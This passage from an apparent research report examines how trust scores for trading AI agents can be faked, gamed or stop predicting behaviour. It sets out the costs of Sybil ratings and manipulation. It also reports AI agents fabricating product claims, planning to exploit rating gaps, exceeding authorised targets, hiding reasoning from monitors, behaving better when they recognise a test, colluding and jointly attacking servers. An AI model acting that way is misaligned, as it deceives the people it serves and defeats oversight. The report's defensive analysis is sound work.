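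*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg et al., 2025) solves a similar problem for anonymous online posting and editing, where users would prefer not to collect their own bad ratings. The user keeps their reputation score private, and each action leaves a one-time ticket with the website. If a moderator later objects, the website posts a penalty against that ticket on a public board. Before acting again, the user must prove that they have checked the board recently (for example, within the last 24 hours), applied every penalty, and still have a high enough score. The proof also marks the old version of the score as used, so the user can't go back to it. The server can check a proof in less than 4 milliseconds.

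The same method could work for agents. B would give A a ticket with each order, and if the goods never arrived, A would post a penalty that B could not leave out of its next proof. With a 24-hour limit, B could still use its old score for up to a day, which is too long for large payments but probably acceptable for small ones. A could not penalise a leak it never noticed.

In ACTA, a private proof hides B only among the agents that could make the same proof, so if just three suppliers score above 0.995, A can narrow B's identity to those three. The draft doesn't settle who should issue the credentials that agents and raters need. An issuer that keeps a list of its customers could identify them later, and if there were only a few large issuers, everyone would have to trust them.

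## Fake identities and bought ratings

The scores so far are reliable only if ratings come from separate customers and an agent can't escape a bad record by changing its name. On the open internet, both conditions are easy to violate. B's supplier could create twenty identities that appear independent, known as Sybil identities, and have them all praise B. If honest buyers still gave B a bad record, the supplier could bring B back under a new name, which is known as whitewashing.

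ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard, is the best place to see how this works in practice, because its records are public.

### Three public registries

The standard has three registries, each a program on a blockchain:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number in the form of a transferable token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each entry contains a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and optionally a link to a file with details such as a proof of payment.
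- The validation registry would store verdicts from independent checkers, which might repeat a computation with money at stake or verify a hardware attestation.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers the first two registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The researchers found that the validation registry, the part of the design intended for high-value tasks, had no confirmed deployment on the main networks in that period.

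| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records that declare no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with feedback only from flagged reviewers | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

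Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. In a separate count of about 34,000 agents, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that 95% had no reviewer. A buyer who looked up an agent at random in the spring would probably have found neither a service nor a rating. The number of registrations has since passed 550,000, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

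### Four conditions for a usable score

The researchers set out four conditions a score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and found that the reputation registry met none of them.

Ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. Because the registry sets no fixed scale, 764 entries on Base exceeded 100, and 730 of them recorded an agent's revenue. An agent with 19 ratings of 80 and one entry for $1,660 in revenue would have an average of 159. Selecting entries by label doesn't solve the problem, because some entries labelled "review" use a scale of 0 to 5 and others use 0 to 100. Quicknode (2026) describes a directory that averages only values from 0 to 100 under score-like labels, but a perfect 5 out of 5 would still count as 5 out of 100.

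A few dishonest raters must not be able to move the score at will. The registry's summary is a plain mean, and an entry can be as large as 10^38. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single entry can move the average to any target τ:

entry = (n + 1)τ − nm

One entry of 290 raises the average of an agent with 20 ratings from 80 to 90. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

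A rating can be trusted only if it reflects a real interaction, but the registry doesn't require evidence of one, and hardly any reviewers offer it. Even among records whose linked file the researchers could retrieve, 95.4% on Ethereum and 98.7% on Base listed neither a payment nor a task. The researchers also checked whether Base reviewers had ever paid by the method used by x402, a protocol for paying online services in digital dollars. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The others may have used free services or paid another way, so they didn't necessarily invent their ratings, but a buyer can't tell which ratings are real.

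Finally, manipulation must cost more than the manipulator can gain from it. On all three chains, the median rated agent needed only one top rating to pass 90, and the only cost was the transaction fee. On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, 259 times the median cost of manipulation. These sums are too small to attract many thieves, but faking a rating for an agent that asks for $500 wouldn't cost any more.

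### What a cap on ratings changes

Suppose the registry limited ratings to a maximum, v_max. After k fake ratings at that maximum, the new average would be (nm + k × v_max) / (n + k). Setting this equal to τ gives the number of fake ratings needed:

k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ), rounded up

For the agent with 20 ratings averaging 80, a maximum rating of 100 and a target of 90, k is 20 × 10 / 10 = 20. The cap therefore makes the attack twenty times as expensive, but at the cheapest rate the 20 ratings still cost only about five cents in total.

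The price rises as the target approaches the maximum. Reaching 99.5, the equivalent of what A's company requires for the order file, would take 780 ratings and cost $2.11. Damaging a good agent is cheaper, since a competitor could bring an agent with 20 ratings averaging 98 below 90 with two ratings of 0, for about half a cent.

An attacker might not need fake identities, because the registry lets a reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

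### How many reviewers are fake

An account needs money for transaction fees before it can post a rating, so the researchers traced who had sent each reviewer its first funds. They flagged a group of reviewers as possible Sybil identities if their funding led back to the same account, directly or through other accounts. They applied the same rule across chains.

A shared first funder suggests common control but doesn't prove it. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same account, and a platform may pay the first fees of everyone who joins. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders but describe no step for excluding the ordinary accounts of exchanges or onboarding platforms. In their registration data, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new agent identities on Base and passed 6,909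 of them to different addresses. The researchers point out that a platform can register agents without operating them all, and a platform that funds reviewers doesn't necessarily control them either.

For some groups, the reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On BSC, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all feedback on the chain. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of these entries. On Base, 80 accounts each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. All 80 received their first money through a smart contract, so the funding test would miss them. The true share of coordinated reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged share. The flagged share for BSC is also based on only about 45 reviewers.

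Not all of the flagged feedback looks like bought praise. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 7 points on Ethereum, but lowered them by 10.3 points on BSC and 9.0 on Base. A script that gives every agent 70 would lower the scores of well-rated agents without anyone having paid for the ratings.

On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the ratings with a declared payment, the same share as among ratings without evidence. They explain this by saying that nobody verifies the declared proofs, so reviewers can enter anything. But 669 of the 770 ratings with a declared payment contained a payment code, and each code pointed to an actual transfer, so invented codes can't explain most of these cases. The reviewers may have cited other people's payments, agents may have paid themselves through Sybil accounts, or the funding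 test may have flagged real customers. The data can't show which explanation is right, because nearly all of the payments went through one shared escrow account, which conceals the final recipient.

The flagged shares are therefore best read as a measure of suspicion. The evidence that ratings are cheap to fake and rarely documented is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the funding test.

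### What the standard's authors expected

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when accepting the client's task. This would have kept out strangers, but B could have authorised its own Sybil identities. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept the requirement, with the caveat that it "only partially mitigates spam". The deployed registry has no such requirement. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators its owner has authorised, and an owner can get round this exclusion by opening another account.

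The later draft also warned that averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, but it left filtering optional. The deployed version requires the buyer's program to supply a list of reviewers, and Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, repeats that this list must not be empty. However, the registry also provides a list of everyone who has rated an agent, so a carelessly written program could easily defeat the rule by sending back that full list and getting the unfiltered average.

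The standard's designers expected other services to assess the reviewers. CryptoSlate similarly describes the registry as a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can calculate their own scores. Judging the raw average as a finished trust score is therefore a little unfair, and the researchers acknowledge that the standard never presented it as one. But they also found that the expected services for assessing reviewers didn't exist yet, so for now a buyer has to filter the ratings itself.

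The researchers sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised their paper after receiving its comments. The paper doesn't reproduce the comments or mention any resulting change to the standard. Its recommendations for the standard's next revision include fixed scales, medians, required evidence of interactions and costs that rise with a reviewer's influence.

### Why newcomers have to pay

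*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies whitewashing with a repeated game. Players meet at random and can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but players can take a new name for free. In one stable arrangement, established players treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have built a record of cooperating. Friedman and Resnick proved that when there are many players and they occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one.

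Suppose B makes a profit of $50 on an honest $500 order and an extra $450 if it keeps the money and sends nothing. If buyers fully trusted new names, B could cheat, change its name and cheat again. Now suppose that all buyers restrict newcomers to small trial orders with a profit of $2 each. If these take as long as normal orders, each one costs B $48 in lost profit:

| Threshold under the Beta rule | Trial orders needed | Profit lost by starting again | Does cheating for $450 pay? |
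|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8 | $384 | yes |
| 0.95 | 18 | $864 | no |

An honest newcomer also loses the $864, because buyers can't tell it from a cheater using a new name.

The dues protect against whitewashing only if B can't fake ratings. If B's Sybil identities can post the 18 good ratings, a new reputation costs five cents instead of $864.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which lets buyers trust newcomers immediately but excludes those who expect to earn less than the fee. The other is a free name that nobody can replace, because an issuer would give each participant only one. Cryptography would prevent the issuer from linking the name to the person.

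On ERC-8004, an agent may not need a new name to hide bad ratings, because its ratings on one chain don't carry over to another. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, scores on the two chains showed no significant correlation, so an agent could point buyers to the chain where its ratings are better. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities on different chains to one main account, so that any penalties would remain if the agent dropped one of the identities. But unless the main account is tied to a real person or company, the agent could presumably open another.

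### Which scoring rules can resist Sybil identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* that no useful scoring rule can prevent agents from gaining by creating fake identities if it treats all identities alike and depends only on the pattern of ratings between them. An attacker can create a fake copy of the whole network in which the fake identities rate each other exactly as the real agents do. One fake identity then has the same position as the best-rated real agent, so the rule must give both the same score.

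A rule can avoid this result by measuring trust from a particular starting point. Suppose A's company trusts a carrier with up to $300, and the carrier trusts B with up to $50. If each limit caps the trust that can pass through that link, at most $50 of trust can reach B from A. B could create 10,000 identities that each trust B and one another with a million dollars, but any trust from A would still have to pass through the $50 link. A trusted starting point isn't enough, though, as the clique in the EigenTrust example showed. Cheng and Friedman therefore also require that making a path longer or splitting it into several never increases the trust it carries.

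Zhang and colleagues apply this approach to payments. If A wants to pay B $40, their system reserves $40 of trust on each link between them. If A reports a good result, the system releases the $40 for reuse. If A complains, the system deletes it, leaving only $10 on the carrier's link to B. As a group, honest buyers therefore can't lose more than the trust honest agents have extended to dishonest ones. This limit held in tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, as the mathematics predicts. Approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents.

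Dishonest buyers could make false complaints to use up the trust between honest agents. To limit this, the system gives a buyer new trust only after it has paid an honest agent and rated the result positively. If paths can have at most four links, each dollar a dishonest buyer pays to honest agents lets it destroy at most $3 of trust between them. A dishonest buyer that needed those services anyway could do this damage at no extra cost.

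The system also assumes that a set of starting agents is honest. New suppliers pay a fee for a link from one of them, which is a practical form of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. The limit applies only to money, so if B leaked A's price list, the damage could far exceed the $50.

### Testing the remedies

A median keeps a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but it treats all identities alike, so Cheng and Friedman's result applies to it. If an agent has 20 ratings of 80, 21 fake ratings of 100 raise its median to 100 and cost less than six cents. At high thresholds, a median is easier to manipulate than a capped mean, which takes 780 fake ratings to reach 99.5 in this example. A median also hides bad experiences when only a minority of customers have them. If buyers rate each order either 0 or 100, an agent that cheats on 40% of its orders has a median of 100.

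Proof of payment would help more if the registry checked that the reviewer had paid the rated agent before rating it. But the supplier could use a Sybil customer to pay B $500 and then recover the money, losing only the fees. A marketplace would have to keep 5% of every $500 order to make 20 such ratings cost as much as the $500 that B could steal, and honest suppliers would pay this too. The rule would also exclude customers who use free services, pay by invoice or want to keep their purchases private. B could still offer real customers a refund in return for a top rating.

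A stake requires reviewers to deposit money that they lose if they lie. If the deposit is refundable, honest reviewers get it back, but so do cheats who aren't caught. Making twenty $100 deposits for a month would cost an attacker about $8 in lost interest at 5% a year. It is also hard to prove a rating false when the order was between two of the attacker's own accounts. Many customers wouldn't deposit $100 to leave a review, so deposits could reduce honest ratings more than fake ones. In *ERC-8259*, another draft registry, the preferred approach combines stakes with trusted issuers and behavioural scores.

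Verified principals come closest to Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names. If each company could have only one record and one vote on each supplier, a company with twenty wallets would no longer count as twenty customers. In regulated finance, such checks involve proof of identity, screening for money laundering, permissions and an agreement on who is liable (Gong, 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*). Requiring these checks would exclude many small developers and anyone who needs to stay anonymous. An attacker could still register shell companies, pay people to lend their names, or buy an established identity. All of these cost more than opening a wallet, so verification is probably adequate for a $500 payment, but it could fail when much more money is at stake.

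Using selected raters lets A start from parties it already trusts, an approach that Cheng and Friedman's result supports. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) uses a list of trusted raters who must follow a fixed format. Under the schema, feedback in another format may move the rated agent into a "COLD" tier. If that applies to feedback from outsiders, a competitor could demote B with a badly formatted review. Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a draft standard for chains of endorsements, also lets an agent refuse to rely on another agent, even if others have endorsed it.

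The main drawback of relying on selected raters is that A ignores good suppliers whose customers aren't on its list. An attacker could also bribe a listed rater or take over its account. If A averaged the listed ratings, one corrupt rater might be enough to mislead it when few others had rated B. Capping how much trust each rater can pass on would limit the damage. For the $500 payment, A's company would therefore do best to accept ratings only from verified companies it already knows, check that they paid B, and limit how much money it risks on each company's rating.

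## Good records that stop predicting behaviour

If B's 400 orders were all real, every customer was independent, and the record is complete, then B's score of 0.98 correctly summarises its past. But A needs to predict what B will do next, with a larger order, perhaps after a model update and with nobody checking.

### Easy orders and planned failures

An agent can build a misleading record without a single fake rating. Suppose a buyer scores B with the exponential average, using ρ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.95. B handles eleven orders honestly and cheats on the twelfth. The failure multiplies its score by 0.9, and each success closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After several rounds, the score settles into a cycle:

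- Before the failure: 0.956
- After the failure: 0.9 × 0.956 = 0.861
- After eleven successes: 1 − (1 − 0.861) × 0.9^11 = 0.956

B can therefore fail one order in twelve forever and still have a score above 0.95 before each failure. With ten successes between failures, the score would peak at 0.949, just below the threshold. At the lower threshold of 0.9, seven successes are enough.

The orders can differ in value. B can rebuild its score on A's $20 trial orders while the rule blocks larger payments. If B fills eleven of these and then steals the $500 payment for a twelfth order, it has completed 92% of its orders but delivered goods for only $220 of the $720 it received, or 31%.

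Designers often want older outcomes to count for less in a score. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes the same kind of average for assigning tasks, so that agents can recover from past errors while consistently poor ones are still penalised. An agent that fails one order in twelve fits neither case. A buyer could catch it by also counting failures over a longer period. B would have five failures in 60 orders, and an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would have at least that many less than 1% of the time. Weighting each outcome by the order's value would also expose the theft, though one large success could then outweigh many small failures. A credential for a specific skill would help only if it also included the size of the jobs.

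B can also split a large request into smaller ones to stay under a limit. It could send three invoices for $500 instead of one for $1,500 to avoid a manager's review, or ask for one line of the price list with each order until it had the whole list. To prevent this, the rule has to use running totals of what A has paid and disclosed. These totals should cover all the agents of the supplier behind B, because otherwise the supplier could spread the requests among them.

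### How much a good record deters cheating

A good record gives B something to lose. Suppose an agent makes $1 of profit on each honest job and has a discount factor of 0.99. This means that it values the profit from the next job at 99 cents, for example because there is a 1% chance that it will stop trading before then. If buyers exclude it permanently, it loses:

0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = $99

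Cheating pays if it brings in over $99 more than an honest job would. That assumes certain detection and no way back into the market. If buyers detect the cheating with probability p, and an equally good new identity costs c, the calculation becomes:

expected loss = p × min($99, c)

| Situation | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|
| Detection is certain and a new identity is unavailable | $99.00 |
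| Buyers detect one case in ten | $9.90 |
| Detection is certain, but an equally good identity costs $5 | $5.00 |
| Buyers detect one case in ten, and a new identity costs $5 | $0.50 |
| Detection is certain, but the agent will leave after ten more jobs | $9.47 |

B makes $50 on an honest order, so with the same discount factor its future profit is worth $4,950. The risk of losing that deters B from keeping A's money, which would make it only an extra $450, because A would certainly notice that the goods were missing. But if a competitor pays $2,000 for the price list and A can prove one leak in ten, B's expected loss from leaking it is only $495, so the same record doesn't deter the leak. It doesn't deter the theft either if B can replace its reputation for less than $450, and fake ratings cost far less than that.

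Detection also achieves nothing unless buyers act on it. Agents can form lasting impressions of one another, as five did in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) over 50 games of Avalon, in which some players are secretly traitors. But *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated a market where experts know which service a customer needs and the customer doesn't. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts, because the customers' agents didn't enforce honesty. For one type of expert, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate service but increased unnecessary service.

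A high score may even make detection less likely. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and therefore complain less often when those sellers lie. Under their assumptions, a flat penalty deters the most trusted sellers 4.6 times less per lie than the least trusted. They correct for this by making the penalty grow with the seller's reputation r:

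penalty = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate above the normal level of mistaken complaints)

Here c sets the overall severity. The figure of 3.6 comes from their model, and they leave measuring the effect on real audit data to future work.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents with a high reputation more freedom and less oversight. This saves money on checks, but it gives an agent planning to cheat once a reason to wait until its score is highest. A's company would do better to limit what any agent can gain from one betrayal, however good its score, for example by holding a large payment until the goods arrive. *MiniRep* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for groups of agents that debate a question. It weighs each agent's conduct on the current question alongside its reputation, so that a sudden change in conduct counts immediately.

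### Experiments with language-model sellers

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o controlled every buyer and seller. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by selling a low-quality one as high-quality. Nobody told the sellers to cheat. Before they acted, the researchers asked about their plans and measured how often the answers showed an intention to exploit each of five weaknesses:

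| Weakness | Stated intention to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Ratings no longer matter just before a seller leaves | 100% |
| A seller can leave and return under a new identity | 63.4% |
| No ratings are visible in the first rounds | 43.4% |
| Good ratings on small sales can support cheating on large ones | 23.2% |
| New ratings take time to appear | 16.2% |

The sellers cheated in about 13% of transactions, much less often than these answers suggest. Still, their plans resemble what people do. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

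The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, set at $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability q, cheating earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, which is less than the $4 a seller earns honestly once q exceeds a quarter. Cheating fell to about 3% of transactions, and both buyers and sellers earned more. A deposit still deters cheating on a seller's last day, when reputation no longer does.

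However, each condition had only five runs, and the deposit barely reduced cheating when the researchers introduced a price war. The buyers could also see the true quality after the purchase, but A can't check in the same way whether a promise of confidentiality was kept.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a falling reputation changes what a seller does. Their sellers used four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, to write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the sellers had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. The platform then lowered a seller's rating when complaints rose, and the seller lost sales, but this penalty alone hardly changed what the sellers wrote.

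The penalty worked only when a program added a note after each fall in the rating, reminding the seller to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. Sellers then invented fewer features until their ratings recovered, then started again. Keeping the note in memory for the rest of the run largely stopped this cycle. Compared with a similar but neutral note and no penalty, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

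For the sellers without memory, a recovered score was therefore a sign of more lies to come. The experiment also shows a limit of the deterrence calculation, which assumes that someone weighs future profits against the gain from cheating. B's supplier may do that when it chooses B's model and instructions, but the model may never connect a lost sale with its own conduct. The models in the experiment are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

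### The same name, a different agent

A buyer scores an agent by name, but the supplier can replace almost everything behind that name. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the developer reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes misconduct harder to detect. If B switched from Sol to Astra, its old record might therefore understate its resistance to planted instructions and overstate how easily a monitor would catch a leak.

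These are the developer's own tests, but they show how much an update can change. The model's name may not reveal the change. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch.

Hu and Rong argue that trust shouldn't simply grow over time, because an agent's objectives may shift, and that systems must be able to reset it quickly. But different changes call for different responses:

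| Change | What a buyer could do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Keep a small part of the old evidence | The supplier's stock and deliveries are the same, but B's decisions may not be |
| Edited prompt or new tool | Reset the categories it affects | A new email tool matters more for confidentiality than for delivery times |
| Hijacked session | Suspend B until the supplier fixes the weakness, and keep the incident on record | The same attack could work again |
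| New owner | Discard the score | The previous owner's conduct says little about the new one |

A full reset is expensive for honest agents. To return to 0.95, B would have to give up $864 in profit, the same as a newcomer. If buyers required a full reset after every update, suppliers would have a reason to postpone updates, including security fixes.

Keeping a tenth of the evidence is a reasonable compromise. B's 392 successes and 8 failures would count as 39.2 and 0.8, giving a score of 40.2/42, or 0.957. B could keep trading, but a single failure by the new model would lower the score below 0.95. With the full record, it would take twelve failures in a row to do that.

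Tomašev and colleagues worry that carrying out a person's malicious instructions may unfairly damage a trustworthy agent's reputation, and they want audits to separate such cases from the agent's own failures. That distinction matters when someone has to pay compensation for a hijacking, but it matters less to A, which shouldn't send B a price list while another planted web page could extract it from B.

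Identities can also change owners, because ERC-8004 makes them transferable tokens. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that a transfer clears the agent's payment address but not its ratings, which stay with the token because they are filed under the agent's number. The buyer can then direct customers to a different service.

Identities with good records may end up with the worst owners. An honest agent that expects $99 in future profit should sell its identity for anything above $99, and a buyer planning a single $450 theft can easily pay that. Since the blockchain records every transfer, A's company could ignore ratings from before the latest transfer. This fails if the old owner sells the account's private key instead, because the blockchain then records no transfer.

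A buyer has to know that something changed before it can reset a score. Hardware attestation can reveal new software if the supplier cooperates, but not a new owner or a hijacked session. The buyer could also test B's behaviour periodically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach but acknowledges that every such method can miss a change, because the model may recognise the test.

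### Good behaviour under observation

Language models' ability to recognise tests is now well documented. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In each, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The models therefore represent the difference internally, but they may not act on it.

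Developers' reports suggest that some models behave somewhat better when they recognise a test. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition of tests and found that it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained only part of the model's improvement.

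More recent evaluations are harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Astra before its release and found few cases of misbehaviour. Transformer reports that Apollo said these low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because the model so often recognised the tests. OpenAI also states that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

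*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites some evidence to the contrary. In one 2026 study, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Another study found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So a clean test result has some value, but how much depends on how the particular model responds to being tested, which a buyer usually can't find out.

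The effect on a trust score could be large. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised conventional tests 99.72% of the time. Suppose B had the same rate and always behaved well when it recognised a test. If B passed 400 audits, only about one would show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, but all 400 would count under the Beta rule, giving B a score of 0.998.

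Realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's deployment simulation method, a new model continues conversations that real users had with earlier models, and graders count the undesirable responses. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real conversations. Of 400 such audits, about 380 would therefore be informative. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the private conversations this method requires. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) found that public chat data can partly replace them.

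For B, a score based on ordinary orders should be more informative than one based on announced audits or on text that B sends to a scanner. But a first order for $20 from an unknown buyer still looks like a test, and a supplier could instruct B to treat it as one. A's company could make its checks harder to spot by using normal-sized orders. It could also test B's discretion without exposing real prices, by putting a few invented prices in a file for B and watching whether a competitor reacts to them.

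### Copies that fail together

Suppose A's company splits an important purchase among three suppliers whose agents each fail on 2% of orders. If the failures are independent, all three fail on about eight in a million such purchases (0.02³). If the agents are copies of one model and always fail on the same inputs, all three fail 2% of the time, 2,500 times as often. Their separate scores of 0.98 are correct in both cases. An instruction planted on a web page could cause this kind of shared failure, because an instruction that hijacks one copy will probably hijack the others.

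Ratings can share errors too. If 20 raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their ratings contain about as much information as two independent ones:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9

Raters may not be independent even if they use different models. Yang and colleagues tested buyer agents built on four models, giving them a choice between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. All four preferred the false listing. The model that chose it least often still did so 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature, and two others chose it at least 95% of the time. If such buyers rated a dishonest seller before discovering the lie, they would all give it similar, undeservedly good ratings.

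A's company could limit how much it buys from agents that share a model, and treat raters that share a model as one group. Both measures require knowing which model each agent runs, which suppliers may refuse to disclose. A small market may also have too few agents that run other models.

Agents can also coordinate deliberately. Transformer describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents jointly attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yang and colleagues cite an auction experiment in which language-model agents colluded tacitly after meeting repeatedly. In a reputation system, B and several other suppliers could give each other top ratings after real orders. Checks against fake identities wouldn't catch them, because the companies and payments are all real.

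*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) treats rating as a repeated game in which agents may report honestly, collude or falsify evidence, and combines context-specific scores with penalties. But it is hard to prove that a favourable rating was a lie. A's company can rely less on such proof by giving its own experience the most weight and downgrading inaccurate raters, as in Wang, Hang and Singh's method. It could also discount ratings that two companies give each other. That would be unfair to suppliers that regularly trade with each other, but A could still count reports from their other customers. Yang and colleagues didn't test their own penalty against colluding sellers.

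### Testing whether scores predict misconduct

These problems would matter less if high scores still predicted good conduct. But no published study appears to have recorded the trust scores of deployed agents and then checked which agents later misbehaved. The market experiments show how simulated agents respond to ratings, and the tests of scoring formulas show whether a formula identifies agents that researchers designed to misbehave.

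The closest evidence comes from deployment simulation, which predicts models' behaviour without using trust scores. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, Williams and colleagues registered predictions for 20 types of undesirable behaviour before GPT-5.4 Thinking went into use. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by more than half, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on deliberately difficult prompts, the more usual test, were correct in only 7 of the 13, about as many as guessing would get. This supports basing predictions on ordinary work, at least for a developer that can replay its own traffic. It doesn't show that a score from B's past orders would predict a leak, especially if B changes its conduct when the stakes rise.

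A direct test of whether scores predict misconduct would be fairly simple to design. A marketplace could record every agent's score on one day, follow the agents for several months, and compare misconduct between high and low scorers, separately for small and large orders. It would need to send some orders to low-scoring agents to have a comparison. To reliably distinguish a misconduct rate of 2% from one of 4%, it would need about 1,100 orders in each group. If the misconduct were leaks, at a rate of 0.1% among high-scoring agents and 0.2% among the others, it would need about 23,500 orders in each group, and someone would have to detect the leaks.
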